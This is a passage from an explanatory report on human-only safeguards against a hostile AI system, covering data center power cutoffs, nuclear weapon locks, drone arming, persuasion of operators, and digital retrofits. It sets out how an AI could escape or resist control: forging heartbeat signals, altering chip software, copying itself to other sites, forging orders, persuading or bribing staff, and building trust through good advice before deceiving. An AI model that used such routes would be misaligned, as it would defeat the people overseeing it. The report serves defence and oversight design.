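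Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a version that is harder to block. Hall reports that each chip would need a regular message from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and would stop without it, so cutting the connection would stop the chips. An AI system might still forge the message or change the chip's software so that it no longer needs one. An ordinary network failure could also stop thousands of computers that posed no danger.

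No network message can block a local mechanical switch, and an attacker has to visit each site to misuse it. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build: "You literally unplug a cable." But someone has to be at the site to use it, so shutting down 100 sites takes either 100 crews or a lot of travel between sites.

A remote shutoff and a manual one can work together. A remote signal could trip a latching device that opens the breakers and keeps them open until someone resets it by hand at the site. A separate lever would trip the same breakers mechanically. An AI system that took over the remote channel could cause an unwanted shutdown or block a shutdown command, but it couldn't turn the power back on or disable the lever. The generators and UPS units would need the same two controls.

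If a site can have only one, the local switch is the better choice for keeping people in control, because it still works after every computer there has been compromised. Staff should be able to reach it within minutes, without passing through a door that needs a network connection to open.

### Copies running elsewhere

Cutting the power at one site doesn't affect a copy of the AI system at another, and copying can be quick. A one-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, which is much less time than a court would need to issue an order and possibly less than a crew would need to get through the building.

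Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that can't quickly re-establish themselves. They conclude that cutting power is unlikely to work if a system can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. Vermeer calls cutting power on a global scale "an almost impossible thing to do".

A local cutoff is therefore most valuable early on, and against systems that need large numbers of specialized chips. Few buildings can run such a system, so people with access to their breakers have more control over it than over one that fits on an ordinary rented server.

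## Locks, keys and two-person rules on weapons

While data center designers try to keep the computers running through almost anything, nuclear weapon designers have two conflicting aims. The weapon has to detonate when the president orders it, and it must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons.

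A hostile AI system could threaten either half of the rule, by trying to fire a weapon or to stop people from firing one. Most locks on nuclear weapons guard against the first threat. Their exact designs are classified, so public sources explain the principles better than they show how well any weapon in service would resist an attack.

### Two people, two keys

The two-person rule applies whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. According to the handbook, both people must have passed screening and must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

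In a US Minuteman missile crew, the rule works like this:

1. A launch order arrives with an authorization code.
2. Two officers open a safe that has two locks. Each officer can open only one of them.
3. They take out a sealed envelope and compare the code inside with the code in the order.
4. If they agree that the order is valid, each puts a key into the control panel and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
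5. A crew in another launch center also has to verify the order and turn its keys.

On a US missile submarine, several officers must agree that a launch order is valid. They keep some of the keys in a safe that nobody aboard can open until the order arrives with the combination.

These arrangements stop one officer from acting alone and give a second person the chance to catch a mistake. But the crew checks only that the order is authentic, not whether it is wise or whether the attack warning behind it is real. The military wants crews to comply reliably. Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how US Strategic Command measures the probability that a crew will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. A forged order that passed the check would presumably get the same response, and adding more people would help little if they all relied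 on the same message.

Whether the launch keys could stop hostile software depends on how they are wired, as it did with the key switches in the Triton attack. The missiles are miles from the crew, so turning the keys sends an electronic command. If the equipment can't produce that command until the keys physically close a circuit, software alone can't launch a missile. Two-person rules that exist only in software, such as an Amazon cloud feature that requires several people to approve a sensitive operation, lack this protection.

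The US also tries to keep people who know how to defeat the locks away from the weapons. A Department of Defense directive bars anyone with Sigma 14 clearance, which covers that knowledge, from two-person teams that could have access to a weapon. An AI system that had read the Sigma 14 files could undo this separation by advising someone on such a team.

### Code locks on warheads

A permissive action link prevents people from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The earliest were combination locks, which the US tested on some weapons in Europe in 1959. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the devices for all US nuclear weapons in Europe, partly out of concern that an ally's forces might take control of them.

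Early electromechanical versions had four-digit codes. Someone trying a new code every 10 seconds would get through all 10,000 in about 28 hours, so later versions limited the number of attempts. Newer ones also have codes of up to 12 digits.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), part of an older safety manual, describes such measures as meant to "prevent or delay" unauthorized use. A delay is useful only if guards can retake the weapon in the meantime, so the lock and the guards depend on each other.

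Ukraine is the best-known case of locks preventing people from using weapons within their reach. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, but Russia controlled the code locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the weapons, so we don't know how long the locks would have held.

People who must be able to fire a weapon have a reason to weaken its lock. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that the Air Force's Strategic Air Command had feared the missiles' codes might be unavailable in a war and had set them all to eight zeros. Until 1977, he said, crews had to confirm this setting as part of their launch checklist. The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. This doesn't quite contradict Blair, because nobody had launched a Minuteman in war.

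A permissive action link blocks software that lacks the code, but it does not ensure that a human enters the code. If the lock accepts codes electronically, software that has the code may be able to send it. Since 2001, the US has managed its codes with a system that includes nine software products. The safest arrangement against an AI system would be to keep the codes off every network and have a person enter them at the weapon.

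Some US weapons also have a command disablement system, which lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. This is a better way to withhold a weapon than a lock, because it still works after someone has stolen the lock's code.

### Goldsboro, 1961

In 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each. In *The final switch*, Wellerstein (2013) reconstructs how close one of them came to exploding. He draws on government documents and an internal film from Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of US warheads.

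The crew could pull each bomb's safety pin from the cockpit with a cord. As the aircraft broke apart, the bomb bay twisted and pulled one pin out. That bomb then went through its normal sequence as it fell. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches operated, its parachute opened and its timer ran. When it hit the ground, another switch sent the signal to fire. Only a "ready-safe" switch, which the crew had left on "safe", prevented the explosion.

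Parker Jones, a Sandia scientist who reviewed the accident eight years later, concluded that three of the bomb's four safety devices had failed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2013). The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina* reports that he also judged the bomb not safe enough for airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. The US continued these flights until 1968, when another B-52 crashed in Greenland.

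The surviving switch shows that one simple, independent device can prevent a disaster after the others have failed, but it is poor evidence that the device was reliable. Sandia's engineers knew of more than 30 other incidents in which the same kind of switch had operated inadvertently. Another reason for doubt is that the impact turned the second bomb's switch to "armed", although it also broke the switch's electrical contacts, according to the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014). That bomb was not close to detonating, because its parachute had not opened and its high-voltage battery had never started.

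The switch would also have responded to an ordinary 28-volt signal, so a stray contact between wires might have triggered it. Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, later said that "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion.

Engineers could never observe enough accidents to prove that such a device is safe enough. To be 95% confident that a switch fails less than once in a million accidents, they would need to see about three million without a failure. They have to establish its safety from the design instead, as Roxey proposed for the grid's most critical equipment. The Goldsboro accident also isn't evidence of how the switch would have performed against an attacker, because nobody was trying to set it to "armed".

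### Strong links and weak links

Modern US warheads are designed to prevent stray electricity from setting them off, as it nearly did at Goldsboro. A barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation, and energy can get in only through switches called strong links. Each switch lets energy pass only after it receives a particular pattern of long and short pulses, and it locks up if the pattern is wrong. A random sequence has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching a 24-pulse pattern.

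Each firing system has two strong links. One requires a pattern that shows human intent. According to the handbook, a person must enter this pattern, and the weapon can't store it. The other link opens when sensors detect the motion of a real flight, such as a missile's climb and descent.

A fire could eventually destroy a strong link, so designers add weak links, parts that the warhead needs in order to detonate and that fail early under stress. For example, a capacitor may stop working at a temperature the strong link can still withstand. By the time the fire is hot enough to breach the barrier, the warhead can no longer detonate.

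The US requires the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to be no more than one in a million per accident, and one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions. As with the trip breakers at Salem, two devices give this protection only if no single fault can defeat both, so the two strong links typically have different patterns.

These requirements are meant to prevent accidents. The pulse patterns have not been secret, because they only have to differ from anything lightning or a damaged wire could produce. A computer that had the pattern and a connection to the weapon could send it. So it matters whether a person enters the intent pattern or presses a button that tells a computer to enter it.

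| Control | Unauthorized person | Accident | Hostile software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people with separate keys | Stops one person, but not two who cooperate | Catches some mistakes; no help in a crash | Stops it only if the keys physically complete the circuit |
| Permissive action link | Stops or delays anyone without the code | Not designed for this | Stops it until it gets the code and a way to send it |
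| Strong link | Not designed for this | Blocks stray energy | Stops it only if no computer can supply the intent pattern |
| Weak link | Not designed for this | Disables the warhead in a fire or crash | No |
| Command disablement | Denies them a working warhead, if someone uses it in time | Not designed for this | Does the same, if a person can trigger it without a network |

### Britain relies on its crews

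US submarine crews need a code from outside to launch their missiles, but British crews don't. The BBC reported in 2007 that Britain's Trident missile submarines have no lock requiring such a code, and that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like the one for a bicycle lock. The Royal Navy relies on discipline, on procedures that involve several officers, and on a handwritten letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

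An AI system that erased the launch codes or cut communications could leave an American submarine unable to fire. A British submarine could still fire, but its captain might have to decide from very little information whether the government still exists. The historian Peter Hennessy has written that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. An attacker who silenced both the navy's transmitters and the BBC could make an intact country look destroyed, although the prime minister's letter might still tell the captain not to retaliate.

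A code lock can also create dependence on whoever supplies it. When the US considered helping Pakistan with permissive action links, Pakistani officials worried that the devices might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons. US officials believe that Pakistan developed its own version.

### Pins, plugs and the master-arm switch

Conventional weapons have simpler controls. Ground crews fit bombs and missiles with safety pins, usually attached to red streamers, and pull the pins out shortly before takeoff. A pin may block a moving part or hold a switch open. An arming plug completes a circuit, so current can't flow without it. In the cockpit, the master-arm switch keeps the weapons from releasing or firing until the pilot turns it on.

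On older aircraft, the master-arm switch often interrupts the power to the weapons directly. On newer ones, a computer usually manages the weapons, and the switch may be only one of its inputs. The US military's standard connection between aircraft and weapons has a "release consent" wire separate from the digital data link. With a pilot aboard, that wire can run through a switch in the cockpit.

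A drone has no cockpit, so an onboard computer has to energize the consent wire. The wire still protects against a single fault, but not against someone who has taken over the aircraft's computers. After takeoff, the remote crew's order to fire reaches the weapon only through software, and an autonomous weapon may not need the order.

The remaining human-only controls are on the ground. People can leave the pins in, keep the arming plugs in a locked box, or refuse to load or refuel the aircraft. A large armed drone can stay up for roughly a day, so a crew that stopped servicing a hostile fleet would ground it fairly soon. The weapons already in the air could still do a lot of damage first. The controls also lose their value if robots take over the loading.

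Requiring a person to approve each target is a weaker safeguard than a pin, particularly when there are many targets and little time. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics raised this problem at a Washington hearing in September.

### From floppy disks to Sentinel

Until June 2019, a US network that sends messages to nuclear forces used 8-inch floppy disks and computers from the 1970s. The Air Force then replaced the disks with solid-state storage. Many people saw the disks as a sign of neglect, while others thought they kept hackers out.

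The disks carried data for a computer, so they were never a human-only control. The network's protection came mainly from its isolation and its unusual equipment. Stuxnet had already shown that isolated systems can be hacked, so an officer responsible for the network was overconfident in telling reporters that nobody could hack a system without an internet address. Replacing the disks probably mattered less than any new connections that future upgrades might add.

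The Air Force plans to replace about 400 Minuteman III missiles, a type that entered service in 1970, with a new missile called Sentinel. It also plans to replace the launch centers and much of the communications equipment. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated the program's cost at about $141 billion, and in 2025 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that some Minuteman missiles might have to stay in service until 2050. Old and new equipment may therefore operate side by side for many years.

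Keeping the old equipment forever isn't a realistic alternative, because parts wear out and suppliers disappear. In October 2010, a hardware fault at a Wyoming base disrupted communication between launch crews and 50 missiles for about an hour.

However, GAO reported in 2018 that military testers had routinely found serious computer vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapons under development that they had tested over the previous five years. A two-person team got into one weapon's computers in an hour and had full control within a day. Another team made a message appear on operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. GAO did not name the weapons, so these findings don't show that Sentinel has the same flaws. In 2022, GAO reported that the agency that builds US warheads was adding digital systems to weapons and to the machines that make them, but had not fully put basic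 cybersecurity practices in place.

The question for human custody of Sentinel missiles is whether the launch keys will physically complete a circuit. The Air Force is unlikely to say publicly, but auditors with the right clearances could check.

### What the written rules require

US policy already keeps people in charge of nuclear use. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

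For other weapons, the main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The term "autonomous weapons" also has no agreed meaning, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

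In June 2026, the president ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defense bill that would write stricter rules into law while urging the military to "maximize uses" of AI. The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Other weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or stop them, and a fail-safe that allows manual control.

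The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. In October, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for strong rules in the final version.

The nuclear ban covers the decision to launch, but the Arms Control Association points out that it doesn't stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which a separate Senate bill would ban. AI could also affect the warnings that lead to a launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already partly automated and that AI could change how they process and present information. A president who made the final decision alone could still be acting on false information.

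Software could also satisfy much of the draft:

| Requirement | How software could satisfy it | A human-only version |
|---|---|---|
| No AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | An officer clicks to approve a plan that an AI system prepared | Keys that physically complete the launch circuit |
| A way to stop the weapon | A "stop" command over the usual network | A power switch on a ground weapon; none for a drone in flight |
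| A fail-safe for manual control | An operator steers through the weapon's own computer | Controls wired past the computer, which need a person on board or beside the weapon |

Written rules are still worth having because they can cover things that no lock can, such as how analysts use AI to interpret a warning, and they give an officer grounds to refuse an improper order. The Senate draft would also require realistic testing and a record of failures and near misses, but the Pentagon office responsible for the tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

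A rule can't stop software from violating it, and officials can change a rule much faster than crews can rewire hundreds of missiles. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that international agreements should turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed country to review its systems with AI in mind.

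The US has turned a policy decision into a physical barrier before. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert. Technicians pinned open a switch in each silo so that the missile's motor could not ignite. Launching one of the missiles would then have required sending a crew back to its silo.

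## Protecting the people who authorize an action from deception and pressure

The pinned switches on the Minuteman II missiles would have stopped any computer from launching them, but a crew given a convincing order could have gone back and pulled the pins. Every control that only people can operate has this weakness. An AI system that can't operate the control can still try to get a person to do so, or to do nothing when they should act. It could use false instrument readings, forged orders, argument, money or threats, or it could rely on the staff's habit of following its advice.

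### False readings

Loyal operators can still act on false readings, as they did while Stuxnet damaged their centrifuges. The safeguard is a gauge connected directly to its own sensor.

The gauge helps only if people look at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. They had little at stake, and an operator at a dangerous control has much more reason to check. But an operator in the middle of a night shift may still skip a gauge that is two floors away. The gauge should be within sight of the control, and the procedure should have the operator write down its reading before acting.

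Staff also need to know beforehand what to do if the gauge and the screen disagree. For a dangerous action, such as opening a dam's gates, staff should proceed only if both show that it is safe. For an emergency stop, an alarming reading on either should normally be enough.

### Forged orders

In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the company's finance chief and several colleagues. A familiar face or voice on a video call is therefore weak evidence of who is giving an order.

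The usual safeguard is to call back:

1. The person who receives the order writes it down and ends the call.
2. They look up the sender's number in a printed directory.
3. They call over a channel that shares no equipment with the first one.
4. The sender reads out a code word from a paper list, and both sides cross it off.

Many office telephones run over the same computer network as the email, so an AI system that controlled the network could answer the call in the third step. A directly wired telephone or the site's own radio is better, provided it works with the computers off.

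The person ordering an irreversible action should come to the site to give the order. This is slow but very hard to fake. An honest manager could still believe a forged order and pass it on in person, so the callback should go to whoever first issued the order.

If nobody answers the callback, the dangerous action has to wait. Emergency stops should not require a callback, because an attacker could then prevent a shutdown by cutting the phone line.

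### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that tested AI systems against skilled human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

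The debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. About eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap, but the AI did no better than the coached debaters when it had to write about 50 words at a time and take about 90 seconds over each message. Without those limits, it wrote nearly 300 words at a time almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the limits. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

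In another of the experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That doesn't show a one-day delay would help.

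For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, it started arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a three-question measure showed a small effect. A single openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

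The covert chatbot had few chances to raise the subject. It did so in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. More chances might not have made it much more persuasive, however. Participants whose usual topics gave it more chances saw its arguments over twice as often, but their views changed no more than other people's.

Participants in the two experiments changed an opinion or gave away part of a pound. Nobody had to break a rule, risk a job or endanger anyone, so their decisions were very different from a trained operator's decision to unlock a weapon. The 21-point figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of persuading a guard.

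Other differences favor the attacker. Both experiments measured average effects, whereas an AI system could try everyone on the duty roster and would need to persuade only the most persuadable person. It might also know about the staff's debts and grievances. At a plant where engineers ask an AI assistant about pumps and alarms all day, it would have many chances to influence them. The result from Velez and colleagues is reassuring about gradual changes in political opinion, but much less reassuring about an assistant that slants its advice on the equipment.

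The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the volume of their claims, so one safeguard is to restrict what an order can contain. A site can accept orders for dangerous actions only on a short form with no space for reasons. It can also allow the person on duty to discuss an order only with named colleagues, face to face.

Labeling messages as AI-generated is unlikely to be enough to protect the people who authorize an action. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels.

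### Payment and threats

The persuasion experiments don't cover bribery or extortion, so the best guide is how institutions already guard against human criminals. An AI system with access to money could pay someone through intermediaries, and that person might never learn who was paying.

Rotation makes bribery harder. If a supervisor draws the pairs for each shift by hand shortly before it starts, an attacker can't know whom to bribe. US bank regulators have long encouraged banks to require staff in sensitive jobs to take two consecutive weeks of leave, because many frauds need daily attention from the person committing them. But rotation requires more people who can work the control, and each is another possible target. A small group with unpredictable shifts is probably better than a large one.

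Threats work only on people who can comply. A bank's time lock protects the manager as well as the money, because the manager can't open the safe early even at gunpoint. Requiring a second key kept in another building similarly protects the operator of a dangerous control, who can't use it alone. Staff can also agree on a harmless-sounding phrase to let a colleague know they are acting under duress.

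Some pressure comes from an employer or a commander, who may have been deceived. A written right to refuse lets a person decline a dangerous action, or insist on confirmation, without losing pay or position. It should also let someone step down from a shift after a threat to their family without having to prove the threat. For nuclear weapons, this right conflicts with the military's wish for launch crews that reliably carry out valid orders. At a power plant or data center, refusing a restart usually only causes a delay.

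### Habitual trust in automated advice

People may follow an AI system that has given good advice for years without needing to be persuaded. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simple flight simulator. Half of them had a computer that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the computer made mistakes and that their gauges were always right.

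When the computer gave students a wrong instruction to act, they followed it in an average of 3.9 cases out of 6. When it failed to announce an event, they missed 2.4 out of 6, compared with 0.2 for the students who had only gauges. The computer was still useful overall, as students who had it handled 89 of 100 events correctly, against 84 for the others.

A second experiment compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. Neither having a partner nor being told to check every prompt made a measurable difference. Teaching students about this error reduced wrong actions from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6, but they still missed as many unannounced events. The partners also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second person with no other work might do better. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about any two-person rule where both people rely on the same screen.

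Professionals also act on false computer alerts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire alert. Afterwards, they said that such an alert was not enough evidence of a fire.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. An AI system planning a deception could build trust in the same way for years.

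More encouragingly, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that excessive trust was much weaker, or absent, when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy and 702 members of the public of similar age and education to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. When an AI gave them wrong advice, the cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the two groups took the test three years apart. Both groups also often rejected correct advice, which would be dangerous if the advice was to shut something down.

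It is uncertain how far any of this applies to a control room. The NRC acknowledges that much of its guidance on human performance comes from other fields, such as aviation and defense, and only a limited amount from experiments in nuclear settings. It seems prudent to assume that trained operators will sometimes follow wrong advice from a system they trust, particularly if checking it is inconvenient.

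The position of the gauge also matters. When written scenarios in Skitka's later experiments presented the computer's advice and the gauge readings side by side, the students no longer favored the computer. They had apparently followed it in the simulator because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they thought the gauges were wrong.

People are less likely to over-rely on an AI system if they make their own decision before seeing its recommendation, according to *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper that summarizes earlier research. An operator could read the gauges and write down a decision before looking at the AI's advice.

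Asking the system to explain itself is a poor safeguard. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports an experiment in which participants agreed with an automated aid in 71% of the cases where it was wrong. Explanations increased their trust in the aid but did not change how often they followed its mistakes.

### How many people should have to agree

The following example is illustrative, and the persuasion experiments don't supply the probabilities. Suppose an AI system has a 0.2 chance of winning over any one person who can authorize a dangerous action. If two people must agree and the attempts are independent, it succeeds with probability:

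0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

With three people, the probability is 0.008. But one forged order could deceive all of them at once. If that has a probability of 0.1, and the AI system otherwise has to win people over separately, its chance against two people is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136

The last column of the table shows the figures if a callback over a separate channel catches nine out of ten forged orders that would otherwise have fooled everyone.

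| People who must agree | Separate attempts only | With a possible forged order | With a call back as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.208 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.136 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.018 |

Adding a third person reduces the risk from 0.136 to 0.107, while adding a call back reduces it to 0.050. The call back only needs to catch more than about 3 in 10 of these forged orders to reduce the risk more than a third person would. Without a call back, even a hundred people could not bring the risk below 0.1.

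The people who must agree should therefore get their information from different sources. One might read the gauge while the other calls back to confirm the order. If both ask the same AI assistant whether the order looks genuine, the second person adds little protection.

### Why one person should be able to stop

Requiring agreement has the opposite effect when the AI system wants to prevent an action. Suppose two people must both act to shut down a data center. The AI system has to win over only one of them, and the chance that it wins over at least one is:

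1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

Suppose an AI system has a 0.2 chance of winning over each person who can authorize a shutdown, independently of the others. If two people must both agree to shut the site down, the AI system can block the shutdown by winning over either one, and its chance of doing so is 0.36. If three people must agree, its chance rises to 0.49. If either of two people can shut the site down alone, the AI system has to win over both, and its chance falls to 0.04. A rule that requires both people also fails when one of them is ill or locked out. The operator who first tripped the Salem reactor by hand had no time to find a second person and get their agreement.

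Dangerous actions should require approval from several people, but one person should be enough to stop a site. This makes unwanted shutdowns more likely. If an attacker who wants a site stopped has a 0.2 chance of winning over each person who can stop it, independently of the others, the chance of winning over at least one is 0.36 with two such people and 0.89 with ten.

Honest mistakes add to this. If each of the ten had a 1% chance per year of stopping the site without good reason, the site would stop needlessly about once a decade. When the computer and the gauges in Skitka's reactor scenario disagreed about whether the core was overheating, the students tended to follow whichever indicated a shutdown. A false alarm on either could therefore be enough to stop a plant.

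Sites can limit the damage if someone is deceived or pressured into using the stop control. Only a few people on each shift need access to it, and it should do nothing except bring the equipment to a safe state. If one person can trip a reactor, turning off its cooling should still require a second person. Restarting should require several people and a call back to confirm the request, so that an AI system can't undo a shutdown by deceiving one person.

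Sometimes stopping is itself the dangerous action, as when it would cut off a hospital or a city in winter. The rule has to follow the harm:

| Action | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Launch a weapon | Several people, after confirming the order over a separate channel |
| Refuse to launch or load a weapon | Any one of them |
| Trip a reactor | Any one operator on duty |
| Turn off a reactor's cooling | Several people |
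| Shut down a data center in an emergency | Any one authorized person on site, unless vital services depend on it |
| Restore a data center's power afterwards | Several people, after a call back |
| Cut power to a city | Several people, although one worker may open a single breaker to save a life |

Managers can undermine these rules by how they treat the first person who stops a site by mistake. They should investigate every stop, because some may be sabotage. But if someone is fired for an honest mistake, colleagues will probably seek a second opinion before using the control, and an AI system would then have two people it could deceive or pressure.

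## Reviewing digital retrofits and remote operation before a manual control is lost

Rules about who may stop a site depend on someone still being able to stop it by hand. Owners usually lose that ability through a series of small projects, each with a sensible reason and often a different manager, and seldom through a decision to give it up.

### How a hand control disappears

In an imaginary substation from the 1970s, the relays are wearing out and nobody makes the parts, so an engineer installs a digital relay. This is a digital retrofit, which replaces mechanical or hardwired equipment with programmable, usually networked, equipment. The new relay can also open and close the breaker, so a designer drawing up a new panel a few years later thinks the manual pistol-grip handle is redundant and leaves it off. Managers then end the night shift at the local depot because the control room can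 do the switching remotely. Ten years later, the last technician who has worked the station by hand retires.

After these retrofits and the move to remote operation, the breaker may still have its trip lever, but nobody nearby has ever pulled it, and the paper procedure describes a handle that no longer exists. Manual operation has effectively ended without anyone approving that decision, even though somebody approved each change that led to it.

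Ordinary change reviews can miss the loss of a manual control. US safety rules for chemical plants require a review before most changes to a process, but they exempt a "replacement in kind", meaning a part that meets the original design specification. If the specification for a relay covers only how fast it must trip and at what current, a networked computer could qualify as its replacement in kind. An owner can close this gap by ruling that a device with software never counts as a replacement in kind for a device without it.

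National statistics on unstaffed substations or digital relays would tell an owner little about a particular site. It is more useful to count how many of the owner's sites have nobody there at night, how many of their protective relays are computers, and how many people have actually run each site by hand. The number of experienced people can fall for years without anyone noticing. Suppose, as an illustration, that a plant has 20 of them and needs two on each of its five crews. If 10% leave every year and nobody trains replacements, the number left after seven years is:

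20 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 9.6

The plant can then no longer put two on every crew, although its equipment hasn't changed.

### What digital equipment does better

The most pressing reason for a retrofit is often that the old equipment is becoming impossible to repair, and an analog control that nobody can repair will eventually stop working as a safeguard. The two reactors at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania date from 1986 and 1990, and their licenses run to 2044 and 2049, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Limerick digital modernisation approved*. Any original electronics would have to last almost 60 years. The NRC says that the number of qualified suppliers of nuclear-grade equipment has fallen over several decades.

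Digital equipment can also report many of its own failures. A digital relay continually checks its memory and power supply and raises an alarm if something is wrong. An electromechanical relay can fail without anyone noticing until a technician tests it or a short circuit occurs. NERC's maintenance standard therefore allows up to 12 years between tests of a digital relay that monitors itself, compared with 6 years for a relay without monitoring.

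Digital protection systems also cause fewer false trips, because they can compare several sensors and disregard one that has drifted. But digital relays have many more settings to get wrong, and NERC has regularly found incorrect settings among the leading causes of relays operating when they shouldn't or failing to operate when they should.

The strongest argument for remote operation may be that it protects workers from arc flashes, in which current jumps through the air and causes an explosion that can kill a person standing at the breaker. Arc flashes injure electricians every year, whereas an AI system taking over a substation is still hypothetical, so it would be hard to defend making people stand in front of live equipment for routine switching. A hand switch on a long cable, wired directly to the trip coil, avoids much of this conflict because it lets a worker open the breaker from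 a distance without software.

Almost all of these benefits remain if the owner keeps a hand control alongside the new equipment. The main exception is the money saved by not keeping staff on site to operate it.

### Limerick's new protection system

US nuclear plants have been slow to replace their analog safety systems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024) attributes this to the perceived regulatory and financial risks of being first to use a new licensing process. Constellation, which owns the Limerick plant, agreed to go first with support from the Department of Energy.

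The NRC approved the project on January 5, 2026. Limerick is the first operating US plant allowed to replace several analog safety systems with a single digital one, according to the NRC's announcement (2026). Constellation (2026) put the cost at $167 million and said it would install the digital control rooms in phases during upcoming refueling outages, so the new system was not yet running when the NRC approved it.

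A project engineer's presentation, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024), lists a digital plant protection system and a separate "diverse protection system", which runs on the plant's normal control computers. These computers also take over the logic of an existing backup for controlling the chain reaction and run new aids that automate some operations of the safety systems.

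The backup is therefore software too, and an AI system that took over both computer systems could disable it along with the main one. The project also moves several functions onto the control computers, so an intruder there could interfere with more of the plant than before.

Whether operators at Limerick keep human-only controls depends on the wiring. In a boiling-water reactor like Limerick's, cutting power to small electric pilot valves opens the larger valves that drive the control rods into the core. A manual switch that cuts this power directly would work regardless of what either computer did. The NRC's announcement doesn't mention such a switch.

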